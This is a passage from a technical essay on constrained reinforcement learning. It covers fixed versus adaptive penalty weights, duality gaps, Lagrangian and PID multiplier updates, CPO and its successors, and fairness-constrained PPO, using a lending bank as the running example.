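An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that never randomises. If a randomised policy is optimal for some weighted reward, a non-randomised policy must therefore achieve the same weighted reward. When the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, that non-randomised policy doesn't solve it, even though it is optimal for the weighted reward. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that the best weights alone solve a constrained problem.

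The essay compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random with equal probability, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy, but an opponent who can adjust will beat it. The weights correspond to the opponent, and the right policy is one against which changing the weights gains nothing. This is why training methods can succeed by changing the weights during training, even though no fixed weights would work. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose *state augmentation*, which gives the policy the current weights as an input and keeps changing them while the agent acts.

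As the weight passes 0.0178, the gap for the bank with three rules drops from 45 points to zero. The drop is so large because the bank has few options. A bank that can decide separately for many types of applicant has many non-randomised policies, and the ones on the trade-off curve may lie close together. A well-chosen weight may then come close to the limit, so the monitoring task is better evidence of what fixed weights can guarantee than of how badly they usually perform.

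Randomised lending also has drawbacks. Two identical applicants could get different answers, and Szepesvári points out that randomised decisions raise questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. However, in a finite problem with *n* constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most *n* states, so a single limit might require a coin toss for only one type of applicant. If the bank bans randomising altogether, the duality gap can return, as it did for the three rules. Even checking whether any non-randomised policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

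### A problem where weights fail completely

Outside reinforcement learning, a mixture of two solutions may not be available at all. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has one variable:

$$\min_{x \in [0,\,\pi/2]} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \epsilon$$

As *x* grows, the cost cos *x* falls and the constrained quantity sin *x* rises, so the best choice is the largest *x* the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this is π/6, and the cost is about 0.87.

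With a fixed penalty weight *c*, the objective becomes cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. This function curves downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at an end. It equals 1 at *x* = 0 and *c* at *x* = π/2. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and breaks the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but gives cos *x*, the quantity to be minimized, its largest value. If *c* is 1, the two ends tie and every point between them is worse.

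This failure is worse than the one in the monitoring task because the right answer is not among the tied solutions. There is also a duality gap. Each penalty weight gives a lower bound on the minimum cost, and the highest of these bounds is 1 − ε, or 0.5, while the true minimum is 0.87. The Lagrange multiplier at the solution, ε/√(1 − ε²), is about 0.58, but using it as a fixed weight selects π/2.

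Randomising would close this gap too. Choosing *x* = 0 half the time and *x* = π/2 the other half gives an average sin *x* of 0.5 and an average cost of 0.5. In reinforcement learning, such a mixture is an available policy. When *x* represents the settings of a single deterministic model, the mixture is unavailable, and a fixed weight may not reach the limit.

### Penalties that start at the limit

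A small change to the penalty solves the cosine problem. A *hinge penalty* charges only for the part of the quantity that exceeds the limit:

$$\min_{x \in [0,\,\pi/2]} \cos x + c\,\max(0,\ \sin x - \epsilon)$$

Up to arcsin ε there is no penalty, so the cost falls until *x* reaches that point, where it equals √(1 − ε²). Beyond it the objective again curves downwards, so the only other candidate is the far end, π/2. The cost there is *c*(1 − ε). The constrained solution wins when

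$$c\,(1-\epsilon) > \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > \sqrt{\frac{1+\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

For ε = 0.5 the threshold is √3, or about 1.73, so weights of 2 and 100 both work. Such penalties are called *exact* because a finite weight recovers the constrained solution itself, not just an approximation. The designer only has to choose a large enough weight instead of finding one particular value.

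The same change helps the bank. With a hinge penalty that applies only to the part of the gap above 30 points, the original decisions score 0.8 − 15*w*, the three extra approvals score 0.4, and refusing everyone scores 0. Any weight above about 0.027 selects the extra approvals, which no weight on the whole gap could do. If the bank can randomise, any weight above 0.0178 selects the mixture that earns 0.533. That threshold is the Lagrange multiplier. Whenever the duality gap is zero, any hinge weight above the multiplier is enough to select the best policy that meets the constraint.

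A hinge penalty also breaks the ties in the monitoring task. Suppose the agent loses 2 units of reward for each unit of time by which a region falls short of its third. The right policy still scores 1/3. Spending half the time in R0 and a quarter in each of the other two regions scores 1/2 − 2 × (1/12 + 1/12), or 1/6.

However, the hinge has to apply to the long-run share of time. At any single step the agent is either in R1 or elsewhere, so a hinge applied at each step would subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent is elsewhere. That is the same as putting a fixed weight on R1, which brings back the original problem. Training with the hinge therefore requires an estimate of the long-run quantity, such as a running approval gap, and the penalized objective is no longer an ordinary reward for each state and action. Very large weights can also cause trouble, since small errors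 in the estimated gap may then outweigh the profit.

"Constraints, not penalties" is therefore too broad a slogan. Ramirez and colleagues themselves count penalties on violations as proper methods of constrained optimisation. The fixed penalty fails in the cosine problem because it does not contain the limit, ε. The hinge penalty includes ε, so a bank that uses one still has to state the largest gap it will accept.

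### What can a single reward express?

These examples are relevant to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Szepesvári argues that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on long-run totals. Methods for a single reward are still useful for these problems because they can train the policy while another procedure adjusts the weights.

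Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what we mean by "express". In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of events. They prove that each kind includes tasks that cannot be expressed by any *Markov reward*, a reward that depends only on the current step and not on earlier history. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists.

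Equal treatment of two groups is a simple case in which no reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Suppose a bank makes one-off decisions and may approve everyone or reject everyone, but may not approve only one group. Let *a* be the reward gained by approving group A instead of rejecting it, and *b* the same for group B. For the two acceptable policies to be equally good, *a* + *b* must be zero. Then either *a* and *b* are both zero and all four policies tie, or one of them is positive and the best policy is to approve only the corresponding group.

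A constraint that sets the approval gap to zero separates the acceptable policies from the others. Miura generalises this in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proving that, apart from degenerate cases, several rewards together can single out any set of non-randomised policies.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly. They prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking given by a combination of several objectives only if the combination is a weighted sum. One of their examples, which is effectively a constraint, ranks policies by a first reward until that reward reaches a threshold and by a second reward after that. No single reward reproduces this ranking unless the two rewards rank all policies the same way, every policy meets the threshold, or no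 policy exceeds it.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, as well as the best one, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy. This may seem too demanding, since a designer mostly cares about the best policy. For any one non-randomised policy, there is always a reward that makes it the best, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But the designer would already have to know that policy to write the reward.

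*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It builds on the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which describe consistent choices between gambles. One of those axioms, *independence*, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option.

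A limit on an average can violate independence. With a limit of 30 points, the bank prefers the three extra approvals to its original decisions, because the original decisions have a gap of 45. Suppose each option is instead mixed half and half with refusing everyone. The mixture with the original decisions has a profit of 0.4 and a gap of 22.5 points, and the mixture with the extra approvals has a profit of 0.2 and a gap of 15. Both are within the limit, so the bank now prefers the more profitable mixture, which contains its original decisions. No weighted sum of profit and gap can produce this reversal.

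Skalse and Abate's result assumes that the single reward uses the same states as the original problem. If the designer adds memory to the state, a reward can express more. In the monitoring task, for example, the designer could reward the agent for following the cycle R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, R0, which satisfies both limits without randomness. The state would have to include the agent's place in the cycle, and the designer would have to work out the cycle beforehand.

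### When the model of the world is uncertain

The zero-duality-gap theorem also assumes that the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. A bank might want its limit to hold in both good and bad economic conditions, without knowing which will occur. In *robust* constrained reinforcement learning, each return takes its worst value over a set of possible environments. The duality gap can then be greater than zero, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

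Their example has two states. The agent earns the main reward in the first and the constraint reward in the second. In the first state it can stay or try to move to the second, and an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From the second state it always returns to the first. For the main reward, the worst case is that attempts succeed often, because the agent then spends less time in the first state. For the constraint, the worst case is that they rarely succeed. The two worst-case returns therefore come from different environments, and no single occupancy measure describes both.

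Ma and colleagues set the constraint level in their numerical example to 1, which no policy can reach, so the gap they calculate is not meaningful. Their formulas do give a real gap at lower levels. With γ = 0.5 and a required constraint return of 1/9, the best policy without memory tries to move 8/17 of the time and earns 1.70, while the lowest upper bound is about 1.73.

An agent with memory could close this gap by tossing one fair coin at the start and then either always trying to move or never trying. Its worst-case main return would be 1.73, and its worst-case constraint return would be exactly 1/9. In a known environment, a policy without memory can imitate that single toss. Here the imitation would need different probabilities for different environments, and the environment is unknown. Whether the gap is zero can therefore depend on which policies the designer allows. Ma and colleagues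 note that a positive gap does not prove that methods with adjustable weights will fail, but the zero-gap theorem no longer guarantees that they succeed.

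## How does training find the right weight by itself?

The *Lagrangian method* gives the constraint a weight of zero at the start and changes that weight as training goes on. In each round, training improves the policy for the current weight and measures how far the policy exceeds the limit. It then raises the weight in proportion to the excess, or lowers it if the policy has room to spare. For a constrained quantity $J$ with limit $d$, the weight, or multiplier, changes by the rule

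$$\lambda_{k+1} = \left[\lambda_k + \eta\,\big(J(\pi_k) - d\big)\right]_+$$

where η is a step size and the plus sign turns any negative result into zero. Without this floor, a bank well inside its limit could end up with a negative weight, which would reward it for widening the gap.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank approves 60% of group A, and approving a share *p* of group B earns it 4*p* − 5*p*² units of profit. Profit is highest at *p* = 0.4, where it is 0.80 and the approval gap is 20 points. If the limit is 10 points, *p* has to be at least 0.5. With a multiplier λ, the bank maximises

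$$4p - 5p^2 - \lambda\,(0.5 - p)$$

and its best choice is *p* = (4 + λ)/10. The table shows what happens with a step size of 5.

| Round | Multiplier | Approval rate in group B | Excess over the limit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.788 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.772 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.4875 | 0.0125 | 0.762 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 |

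The first excess of 0.10, multiplied by 5, raises the multiplier to 0.5. Each later round halves the remaining distance to 1, so training approaches the right weight without anyone having to know it in advance.

The multiplier usually settles at the same value whatever the step size, but the step size changes how it gets there. With a step size of 1, the multiplier needs 22 updates to reach 0.9, compared with four at a step size of 5. With a step size of 15, it overshoots to 1.5, falls back to 0.75 and still settles at 1. With a step size of 20, it never settles. The multiplier alternates between 0 and 2, and the approval rate between 40% and 60%.

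The classification experiment by Ramirez and colleagues also worked with a wide range of step sizes. Those that reached the target ran from about 0.002 to 100, and all of them led to a final multiplier between 1.83 and 1.86. That range lies between 1 and 2.15, the neighbouring fixed weights between which their penalised classifier had jumped past the target.

### The multiplier as a price

The final multiplier also measures how much the bank's best profit changes when its limit changes. At a multiplier of 1, moving the limit by one percentage point changes the profit by about 0.01 units. Relaxing the limit from 10 points to 11 raises the best profit from 0.75 to 0.7595, and tightening it to 9 points lowers the profit to 0.7395.

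This value of the multiplier applies only near the current limit. The multiplier settles at 1.5 if the bank sets the limit at 5 points, and at 2 if the limit is zero. With a limit of 20 points or more, it stays at zero because the bank's most profitable policy already complies. In the proof by Paternain and colleagues, the multiplier is the slope of the curve that gives the best return at each constraint level, and that slope changes along the curve.

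Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues traced such curves for eight simulated robot tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training policies at 25 fixed weights for each task. The slope varied a lot between tasks and between limits within one task. So a bank that wants to know what a much stricter limit would cost has to train again at that limit.

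If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows without bound. Suppose a separate rule stops our bank from approving more than 45% of group B. The excess then stays at 0.05, and the multiplier grows by 0.25 in every round for as long as training runs. Ramirez and colleagues point out that such growth often means the constraint cannot be satisfied, which makes it a useful diagnostic. Training with a fixed penalty would return a policy without this warning. But a multiplier that is still growing when training ends does not prove that the constraint is impossible to satisfy, because training may have been too short. In Ramirez and colleagues' classification experiment, the runs with the four smallest non-zero step sizes ended with multipliers between 0.2 and 1.63, which were still rising towards 1.83.

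### From the bank to a neural network

In the example, the bank finds its best policy afresh in every round. That would take far too long with a neural network, so in practice training improves the policy a little, adjusts the multiplier, and repeats. PPO needs only a small change for this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the combined advantage as

$$A_r(s,a) - \lambda\, A_c(s,a)$$

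where $A_r$ is the advantage for the reward and $A_c$ is the corresponding figure for the constrained quantity. Suppose that approving a particular applicant from group B earns 0.02 less than the policy's average action and reduces the gap by 0.03 more. At λ = 0.5 the combined advantage is −0.02 + 0.015 = −0.005, so training makes approval less likely. At λ = 1 it is +0.01, and training makes approval more likely.

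Updating the multiplier takes almost no computation, since each update is a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. Ramirez and colleagues timed five runs each of constrained and penalised training. On their classification task, the constrained version took 5.68 seconds and the penalised version 5.40, an overhead of 5.2%, but the 0.28-second difference is about the size of the normal variation between runs. For the network with a limit on its active parameters, the times were 8.30 and 8.17 minutes, an overhead of 1.6%. Neither task was reinforcement learning, where the overhead is likely to be higher because designers often train a second value network for the constrained quantity.

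### Why the multiplier overshoots

The gradual updates make the approval rate swing above and below the limit, a problem the worked example doesn't show. Suppose that in each round the bank's approval rate in group B moves only a tenth of the way towards the best rate for the current multiplier, as it might when a network learns slowly. With the same step size of 5, the approval rate reaches 50% in round 8, but by then the multiplier has climbed to 2.44. The multiplier rises in every round in which the bank breaks the limit, so it peaks just as the bank starts to comply. The approval rate keeps rising, to 54.8% in round 14, while the multiplier falls. By round 22 the bank is breaking the limit again, and around round 28 the approval rate falls to 47.7%. The swings shrink over time, but until they die out the policy is alternately too strict and too lax.

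Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this as a familiar control engineering problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call *integral control*, and such a controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. They saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most environments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks where robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

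Noise makes this worse because training estimates the gap from a limited batch of decisions, so the multiplier also reacts to random variation. The policy's response to a given multiplier also drifts, because the policy is learning to earn more reward at the same time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillations to this combination of lag, noise and drift.

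A third cause is that a small change in the multiplier may make the best policy jump. The earlier bank with three lending rules switches from a policy with a 45-point gap to refusing everyone as the weight passes 0.0178. The bank in the worked example can choose any approval rate, so its policy changes smoothly.

### Slowing the multiplier down

One remedy is to let the policy learn much faster than the multiplier changes. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) proved a convergence result for one such method, RCPO, in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. Let $\eta_1(k)$ and $\eta_2(k)$ be the step sizes of the multiplier and the policy in round *k*. Each sequence must have an infinite sum, so that the multiplier and policy can move as far as they need to, and a finite sum of squares, so that noise averages out. The ratio $\eta_1(k)/\eta_2(k)$ must also shrink to zero. Step sizes of $1/k$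 for the multiplier and $1/k^{0.6}$ for the policy meet all of these conditions.

Under these conditions, and with bounded noise, training converges to a fixed point. To show that this point satisfies the constraint, Tessler and colleagues also assume that reducing the constrained quantity step by step never gets stuck at a policy that still breaks the limit. This assumption is plausible for a bank that can always close its gap by lending to nobody. The result does not guarantee that the fixed point earns the most reward possible.

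RCPO had mixed results in experiments on six simulated robots, whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. The experiments compared it with fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. For the humanoid robot, torque exceeded the limit with all four fixed weights but stayed within it with RCPO, at 24.3%. On three of the other robots, RCPO ended slightly above the limit, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. One of these three, a two-legged walker, didn't need a penalty. With a weight of zero, it used 24.6% torque and earned a reward of 3,364, compared with 592 under RCPO.

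A slow multiplier also lets the policy break the limit for longer before the weight catches up, as Stooke and colleagues point out. This matters a great deal if the bank is learning from real applicants, but hardly at all if training happens entirely in simulation.

### Reacting to the present violation

Stooke and colleagues instead add two terms to the multiplier, which gives the rule that engineers call PID control:

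$$\lambda_k = \left[K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\right]_+$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the current excess over the limit, and $I_k$ is the running sum of past excesses, which cannot go below zero. The last variable, $\partial_k$, is the increase in the constrained quantity since the previous round, or zero if it fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. When $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

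In the slow-learning bank, we can keep $K_I$ = 5 and add a proportional term with $K_P$ = 30. The first excess of 0.10 now produces a weight of 3.5, of which 3 comes from the new term. As the gap shrinks, that part of the weight shrinks with it immediately, even though the running sum has not yet fallen. The approval rate passes 50% in round 7, peaks below 50.5% and never falls back under the limit.

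In the Safety Gym tasks, proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of values of $K_I$. A very large $K_I$ could also remove it, but the weight then swung between its extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the third term prevented the initial overshoot because it raises the weight while the cost is climbing, before the robot breaks the limit.

Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain Lagrangian method, even after substantial tuning. Spoor and colleagues ran 2,480 training runs and found that neither kind of update was consistently better. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 25, PID control earned the higher return and stayed within the limit. In another, with a limit of 10, it averaged a cost of 27.5 while the plain method averaged 9.1. They used the same constants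 for every task, so poor tuning may be part of the reason, but having to tune the constants for each task brings back some of the trial and error that the multiplier was supposed to replace. The tuning is still less risky than choosing a penalty weight, because badly chosen constants lead to a missed limit, which anyone can check.

### An old method in a new form

Decades earlier, optimisation researchers had a different remedy, the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the violation. If the excess is *g*, the penalty is λ*g* + (*c*/2)*g*², and its slope is λ + *cg*. The effective weight is therefore the accumulated multiplier plus *c* times the present excess, the same combination as in proportional-integral control. In the bank example, a squared penalty with *c* = 30 would add the same 3 units to the first weight.

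*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proved that the two methods are equivalent. For constraints that require exact equality, they produce identical sequences of models, given matching constants and starting points. For limits such as a maximum gap, the sequences can differ, but both methods can settle at the same solutions. The equivalence guarantees that, with a large enough $K_P$ and small enough step sizes, proportional-integral control converges to any well-behaved local solution from a nearby starting point. It previously lacked this guarantee.

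The guarantee covers the cosine problem from the previous section, which no fixed weight can solve. Plain multiplier updates also fail on it, because they circle the solution or stop at one end of the interval. Ramirez and colleagues used proportional-integral updates instead and recovered the right answer at every limit they tested.

The equivalence requires a single policy step between multiplier updates, but PPO normally takes several passes over each batch, so the result doesn't normally apply to it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in such cases. They also warn that a very large $K_P$ can slow convergence and that the right size depends on the unknown solution, so $K_P$ still needs tuning.

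*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adds a running estimate of the disturbances and gradually tightens the limit, starting from the policy's current level. This reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% on a set of robot tasks. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero if the policy meets the limit and the largest allowed value if it does not. They replace this jump with a smooth response that can begin before the policy breaks the limit. Their proof that the result is optimal needs a smoothing constant that depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown at the start.

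### When no single policy is right

Damping does not help if the solution is a mix of two policies and training can only produce one or the other. This happens to the bank with three lending rules when the limit is 30 points. When the multiplier is below 0.0178, the bank keeps its original decisions and is 15 points over the limit, so the multiplier rises. When the multiplier is above 0.0178, the bank refuses everyone and is 30 points under the limit, so the multiplier falls twice as fast. In the long run the bank uses its original decisions in two rounds out of three, which matches the best randomised policy. But whenever training stops, the last policy either breaks the limit or lends to nobody.

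The monitoring task has the same structure. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a remedy called *state augmentation*, in which the policy network takes the multipliers as an input and the multipliers keep changing after training. During training, the method samples many combinations of situations and multipliers, without updating the multipliers by any rule, and trains the network to choose the best action for each combination. After deployment, the multipliers start at zero. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, compares what it has collected with what each constraint requires, updates the multipliers by the usual rule, and continues. Each multiplier thus records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement, and when the shortfall grows large enough, the network switches to different behaviour.

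Their theorem makes two claims about the resulting sequence of actions. The first is that, with probability one, every constrained reward reaches its required level when averaged over the long run. The second is that the expected long-run average of the main reward is at least

$$P^\star - \frac{\eta B^2}{2}$$

where $P^\star$ is the best average that any policy within the limits can achieve, and *B* is the furthest that a constrained reward can be from its required level in a single step. With *B* = 1 and η = 0.01, for example, the loss is at most 0.005. A smaller step size reduces this loss, but it also lets a larger shortfall build up before the behaviour changes.

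The theorem assumes that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, that the measured averages are unbiased, and that the network has learned the best policy for every multiplier, which a real network only approximates. In a simulation, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs of 200,000 steps.

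The theorem does not guarantee that the method ever finds an optimal policy. None of the policies it switches between has to meet the limits, so a version frozen at some point may not meet them. Ordinary Lagrangian training has the same weakness and reacts more slowly. In the monitoring task, the policy changed about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier made different behaviour preferable, because the network had to relearn that behaviour each time. Averaging all the policies from a training run would also give the right long-run totals, but with neural networks that can mean storing every version. Developers of language models face a similar choice between the averaged policy and the final one.

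For a lender, a limit that holds only on average over time is a weak guarantee. The bank with three rules could meet it by approving group A far more often than group B for two months and then rejecting everyone in the third. The bank would also have to keep measuring the gap after deployment. If the limit is on equal opportunity, the bank would mismeasure the gap because it can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and the multiplier would then adjust to the wrong value.

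## Can the constraint act on the policy update instead?

A Lagrangian method penalizes the policy for breaking the limit and raises the penalty until the policy complies, so the policy may break the limit for much of its training. Researchers have also tried building the constraint into the policy update. One way is to allow only updates that should keep the policy within its limit, which removes the need to choose a weight but takes more computation. Another is to lower the scores of decisions that widen the gap, which takes little computation but still requires the designer to set weights by hand.

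### Updates that have to respect the limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve a small constrained problem at every update. Their method, CPO, uses the latest batch of decisions to estimate how a change in the policy would affect both the reward and the constrained quantity. It then looks for the new policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

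Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $J_c$ is the long-run total of the constrained quantity, and *d* is its limit. As in the previous section, $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for the reward and for the constrained quantity. The last condition defines the *trust region* by keeping the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, below a small number δ. As with PPO, the estimates are reliable only for policies close to the one that produced the batch.

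Even this local problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO replaces the curves with straight-line approximations. Let *x* be the change in the network's parameters, *g* and *b* the slopes of the reward and the constrained quantity, and *c* the current excess over the limit. The problem becomes

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top H x \le \delta$$

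where the matrix *H* describes how strongly each change in the parameters affects the action probabilities. When the trust region limits the step, the solution points in the direction $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. CPO therefore also weighs reward against the constraint, but it calculates the weight from scratch at every update. No past violations build up in it, so it does not have the lag that makes an ordinary multiplier overshoot.

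Because the straight lines are only approximations, CPO then checks the proposed step against the batch and shortens it until the estimated constraint holds. If the policy is so far over its limit that no policy in the trust region complies, CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which reduces the constrained quantity as much as the trust region allows.

The bank example from the previous section shows both kinds of step. The bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which are its most profitable rates, and its limit is a gap of 10 points. With δ = 0.01, measured on group B's applicants, the approval rate for group B can move by about 7 points per update. Complying takes 10 points, so the first update is a recovery step to about 47%. The second update can reach the limit, and the bank stops at exactly 50% because raising the rate further would reduce profit. At that point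 the calculation gives a multiplier of 1, which the Lagrangian method reached only gradually. When the bank learned slowly under that method, its approval rate for group B overshot to almost 55%.

CPO would perform worse in practice than in this example, because here the gap is exactly linear and the bank measures it without error.

### How well CPO keeps to its limit

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit:

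$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average advantage, in size, that the new policy has for the constrained quantity in any state. The bound assumes that the update solves the local problem exactly. It also becomes very loose when the policy plans far ahead. Suppose δ = 0.01, $\epsilon_c$ = 0.1, and each step costs between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the bound allows an excess of 1.27, when the largest possible total is 10. At γ = 0.99, it allows an excess of 140, but the total can never be more than 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

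The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the constrained quantity close to its limit in every task. A method that used the same trust-region updates with an ordinary multiplier was often well above or below the limit during training. In one task, a four-legged robot complied until it learned to run at around iteration 350, and then its violations increased faster than the multiplier could adjust. In two simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

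Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty weight of 1, the four-legged robot had huge violations, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

Achiam and colleagues usually left a margin for error by limiting the quantity they cared about plus the predicted chance that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. A bank could similarly train with a limit of 8 points when its real limit is 10.

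### A successor that always has a step to take

New methods, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), still build on CPO. Another successor handles policies that start outside the limit. CPO's local problem has no solution when the trust region contains no compliant policies, and Achiam and colleagues gave a recovery step only for a single constraint.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a hinge penalty to the local problem. The update may exceed the limit, but the penalty subtracts σ from the objective for each unit of excess, so there is always a best step, however many constraints there are. If σ is larger than every multiplier and a compliant step exists, the best step is the same as with a hard limit. They prove that, in an idealised version of the method, a policy outside its limits never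 moves further from them. Their practical version uses PPO's clipping and further approximations, so the proof does not cover it directly.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with CPO on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their method met the limit in six tasks, while CPO met it in four, and their method earned more reward in all eight. The largest relative difference was for a swimming robot, which earned 147 with their method and 39 with CPO. In the two tasks where their method exceeded the limit, its average costs were 29.8 and 31.4, slightly higher than CPO's.

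The figures above come from models trained with only one seed and tested with ten, although Sun and colleagues repeated the training five times for their learning curves. For one task, their table gives CPO and another method the same four figures, which looks like a copying error. The new method's weight, σ, does seem easy to choose, since varying it from 5 to 40 changed the reward by less than 10% in every task.

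### Marking down decisions that widen the gap

Yu and colleagues wanted something simpler than CPO, which they considered slow to train and unreliable after a limited amount of training. They keep PPO and its reward, and change only the advantage estimates. Let $\Delta_t$ be the fairness gap before the decision at time *t*, calculated from all the decisions so far, and let ω be the largest gap the designer tolerates. PPO then uses the adjusted advantage

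$$A^{\text{fair}}_t = \beta_0 \hat A_t + \beta_1 T_t + \beta_2 C_t$$

The *threshold term*, $T_t = \min(0,\ \omega - \Delta_t)$, is negative whenever the gap exceeds ω. While the gap exceeds ω, the *change term* is $C_t = \min(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1})$, which is negative only if a decision widens the gap further. If the gap is within the limit, both terms are zero and PPO trains on the ordinary advantage.

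The idea comes from control theory. To show that a system will settle at a certain point, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. For a cooling cup of coffee, the difference from room temperature is one example. Yu and colleagues use the fairness gap in the same way. Calculating its exact rate of change would require a full model of the environment, so they use the measured change from one step to the next.

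Suppose the tolerated gap is 0.05 and the current gap is 0.20. The bank can choose between two decisions, one that would widen the gap to 0.23 and one that would narrow it to 0.17. The table shows the two terms for each decision and their weighted sum when β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5.

| | Gap widens to 0.23 | Gap narrows to 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold term | min(0, 0.05 − 0.20) = −0.15 | min(0, 0.05 − 0.20) = −0.15 |
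| Change term | min(0, 0.20 − 0.23) = −0.03 | min(0, 0.20 − 0.17) = 0 |
| Weighted sum | −0.09 | −0.075 |

The decision that widens the gap loses 0.015 more than the other one. That difference comes entirely from the change term.

### The threshold term cancels out

The threshold term depends on the gap before the decision, so it is the same for every action the bank could take. Policy gradients ignore such a constant. If *k* is any number that does not depend on the action, its average contribution to the gradient is

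$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = k\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = k\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The threshold term marks every action down by the same amount. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, this cannot make all the actions less likely, and on average the term does not pull the policy in any direction. Yu and colleagues, however, describe it as creating a region of attraction around the tolerated gap.

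The term can still affect training indirectly. Its contributions do not cancel exactly in a finite batch, so it adds noise. PPO's clipping also treats positive and negative advantages differently, and subtracting a constant can turn a positive advantage negative. The term can therefore change which decisions PPO clips after the first pass over a batch. Neither effect reliably makes a policy fairer.

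The same expression would work differently as part of the reward. Yu and colleagues compare their method with a version of PPO that subtracts max(0, $\Delta_t$ − ω) from the reward, which is the same as adding the threshold term. Later rewards count towards the value of earlier decisions, so a decision that narrows the gap gets credit for the smaller penalties that follow. It doesn't get that credit when the expression is only in the advantage.

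### The change term looks one step ahead

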